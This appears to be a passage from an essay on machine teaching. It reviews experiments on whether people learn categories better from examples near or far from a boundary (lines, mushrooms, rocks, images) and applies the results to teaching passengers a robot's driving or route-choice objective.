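(b + L)^γ ÷ [(b + L)^γ + (b + S)^γ]

The similarity of two lines is exp(−c × difference in length), and b stands for irrelevant memories. The exponent γ represents how much evidence the learner retrieves before deciding. If γ is large, even a slight difference between L and S determines the answer, but if it is small, the learner often gives the less likely answer. Patil and colleagues fitted the model to data from Giguère and Love's experiment and got b = 5.07, c = 2.96 and γ = 4.8. To model a learner with practically unlimited memory, they multiplied γ by ten.

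Suppose a lesson contains ten copies of one short line and ten copies of one long line. The table gives the probability that the learner with limited memory correctly calls a new line long. The lengths in the near pair come from Patil and colleagues, and those in the far pair are invented.

| Length of the new line | Trained on 0.435 and 0.565 | Trained on 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 71% | 65% |
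| 0.75 | 71% | 96% |
| 0.95 | 65% | 95% |

With the larger γ, every number in the table would be above 99 percent. The learner with limited memory does slightly better after the near pair when the new line is close to the boundary, and much worse when it is farther away. More repetition would help only a little. Even after endless copies of the near pair, this learner would correctly identify a line of 0.75 only 86 percent of the time.

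Patil and colleagues computed the best set of 20 lines for each kind of learner. For the one with limited memory, it consisted of two clumps far from the boundary. For the one with nearly unlimited memory, many sets were equally good, as long as the longest short line and the shortest long line were equally far from the boundary. They chose two of these, one with clumps near the boundary and one with lines spread evenly outward, and added random sets for comparison. The model predicts these error rates:

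| Training set of 20 lines | Limited memory | Nearly unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
| Two clumps far from the boundary | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Spread outward from the boundary | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Two clumps near the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random | 33.2% | 26.2% |

No learner can do better than 21.6 percent, because the correct categories in the test were partly random.

Patil and colleagues then taught 600 people on Mechanical Turk with one of the four kinds of set and tested them on 60 lines. People did worst after the near clumps, significantly worse than after random sets. Those who had seen the far clumps or the spread set did better than both of the other groups. If the groups were of equal size, the far clumps led to scores about half a standard deviation above the near clumps and a quarter above the random sets. (This assumes that the paper swaps two of its test statistics, since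 in the printed order they contradict its own finding that the near clumps did worst.)

People learned less from the near clumps than from the random sets, even though all the labels in the near clumps were consistent with the boundary. The labels in the random sets were drawn with the same randomness as the test, so about four of the 20 in an average set contradicted the boundary.

When the two lines from the near clumps appeared side by side, 97 percent of participants correctly picked the longer one, so the difference in length was large enough to see. During the lesson, however, the lines appeared one at a time and in different places, so people had to compare each line with their memory of the others. People watching robot examples also have to remember one trip while they watch the next.

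Each of these sets contained 20 lines, so none was minimal. The near clumps are closer to a minimal pair repeated many times, and their failure suggests that repeating a difficult pair is a poor way to add redundancy. The experiment gives less reason to prefer clumps to variety, because the model predicted a small advantage for the far clumps over the spread set, but people did about equally well with both (p = .42).

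### Other experiments with difficult examples

Basu and Christensen (2013), in *Teaching Classification Boundaries to Humans*, found an even larger effect with drawings of mushrooms that differed in three features. In a 13-person pilot study, participants answered 53.6 percent of questions correctly after seeing the examples closest to the boundary, barely better than guessing, compared with 71.7 percent after seeing random examples (p = .001). Participants complained so strongly about the difficult examples that Basu and Christensen dropped those examples from the main study.

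The main study used mushrooms with four features and compared several teaching methods with random examples. The most successful method raised scores from 61 to 73 percent among 11 people (p = .007, or about .03 after a Bonferroni correction for four comparisons). It began with easy mushrooms, displayed the difficulty of each one, and focused on kinds the learner had misjudged or not yet seen. Focusing on those kinds didn't help by itself, probably because without a limit on difficulty it mostly selected mushrooms near the boundary. *Becoming the Expert* (2015) points out that STRICT fixes the order of the images in advance, so it cannot adapt to the learner's answers.

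People can sometimes learn well from difficult examples. Basu and Christensen describe an earlier experiment by Castro and colleagues in which people had to locate a boundary between egg shapes that varied along one dimension. In the best lesson, each example halved the remaining range, so the examples got closer and closer to the boundary. Learners who approach the boundary in steps can compare the difficult examples with clear ones, but the people who saw only clumps near the boundary had no clear examples to use.

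*Procedural-Memory, Working-Memory, and Declarative-Memory Skills Are Each Associated With Dimensional Integration*, a study of how people learn categories of sounds, also cites some evidence that starting with difficult items helps when a category depends on several dimensions at once. However, the mushrooms and the insects varied in several features too, and lessons that began with or consisted of difficult examples did badly in those experiments. So this finding is not clearly more relevant to robots than the experiment with lines, even though a robot's objective also combines several features.

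In *Gradient-Based Algorithms for Machine Teaching*, Wang, Nagrecha and Vasconcelos (2021) assume that people learn as well as an optimal program, and always add the images that a simulated learner currently finds hardest. They report that people on Mechanical Turk learned substantially more from these images than from those chosen by earlier algorithms. This is the clearest challenge to the idea that a teacher must model people's weaknesses to teach them well. It is weaker evidence for showing items near the boundary between categories, because the algorithm favors images that the simulated learner gets badly wrong, which can be far from the true boundary. Lee and colleagues used a similar method when they chose robot trips that contradict what a viewer expects.

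In *Model-guided search for optimal natural-science-category training exemplars*, Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues found that people classified new rocks better after training on a broad range of examples from each type than after concentrated training on a few. Rocks of one type differ in many ways, so a small set can easily leave out a kind that appears in the test. The same problem arises with driving maneuvers, but not with lines that differ only in length.

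### From labels to trajectories

We can compare these results with robot examples by treating each environment as an item and the robot's choice as its label. The delivery robot goes around mud if the detour takes fewer than three extra steps per muddy square, and otherwise goes through it. This rule sets a one-dimensional boundary at 3 between the two labels.

The robot's first two trips, with possible detours of two and four steps, show that the penalty is between 2 and 4. Two clearer examples, a two-step detour around four muddy squares and a trip through one square to avoid a ten-step detour, would show only that it is between 0.5 and 10. A viewer who settles on the midpoint, 5.25, would wrongly expect the robot to take the four-step detour. The lines had a natural middle that people could guess, but for a trade-off, a viewer could just as well think in ratios and guess 2.2. A teacher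 who uses only clear examples therefore has to know how people choose a value within the range.

But a robot example can be made easier to judge without loosening the limits it puts on the penalty, whereas a line can only become easier to classify by moving away from the boundary. Trips X and Y from the earlier mud example also put the penalty between 2 and 4, but each wrong choice loses twice as many points. If people's tolerance is a fixed number of points, the larger loss makes each choice easier to judge.

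In most other ways, trajectories are harder for people to learn from than labels. Singla and colleagues' workers might misjudge an insect's head, but they were unlikely to misread the species' name, and they already knew the only other species it could be. A passenger has to recognize the maneuver and think of the alternatives unaided. People who struggle with examples near a boundary even when they know the answer are therefore unlikely to find similar robot examples easier.

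Still, a trajectory can contain information that a label leaves out. A car that leaves a wide gap when it merges behind another shows more caution than one that merges close behind, whereas the label "butterfly" is the same for an obvious butterfly and a doubtful one. Passengers who notice the gap might learn more from one merge than a worker learns from one labeled image.

Learners who see only a label or a trajectory aren't told the reason for it. *Teaching categories to human learners with visual explanations* (2018) describes lessons that also highlight the parts of an image that matter for its category. On average, people taught this way did better on new images than people taught with existing methods. Wang and colleagues consider the evidence on such explanations inconclusive, because the improvements were small and some studies found harm. The equivalent for a car would be pointing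 out the braking as it happens, rather than only mentioning it beforehand.

The tests also differ in which training examples people need. Patil and colleagues spread their test lines evenly over the whole range, so most were far from the boundary, where clear training examples are enough. In the limited-memory model, the near pair has its small advantage only for lines close to the boundary. This fits the 2021 grid-world result that a lesson of only highly informative examples helped people on difficult tests but not on easier ones. A passenger who wants to know what the car will do in ordinary traffic may therefore need different examples from an inspector who has to predict its decisions in borderline cases.
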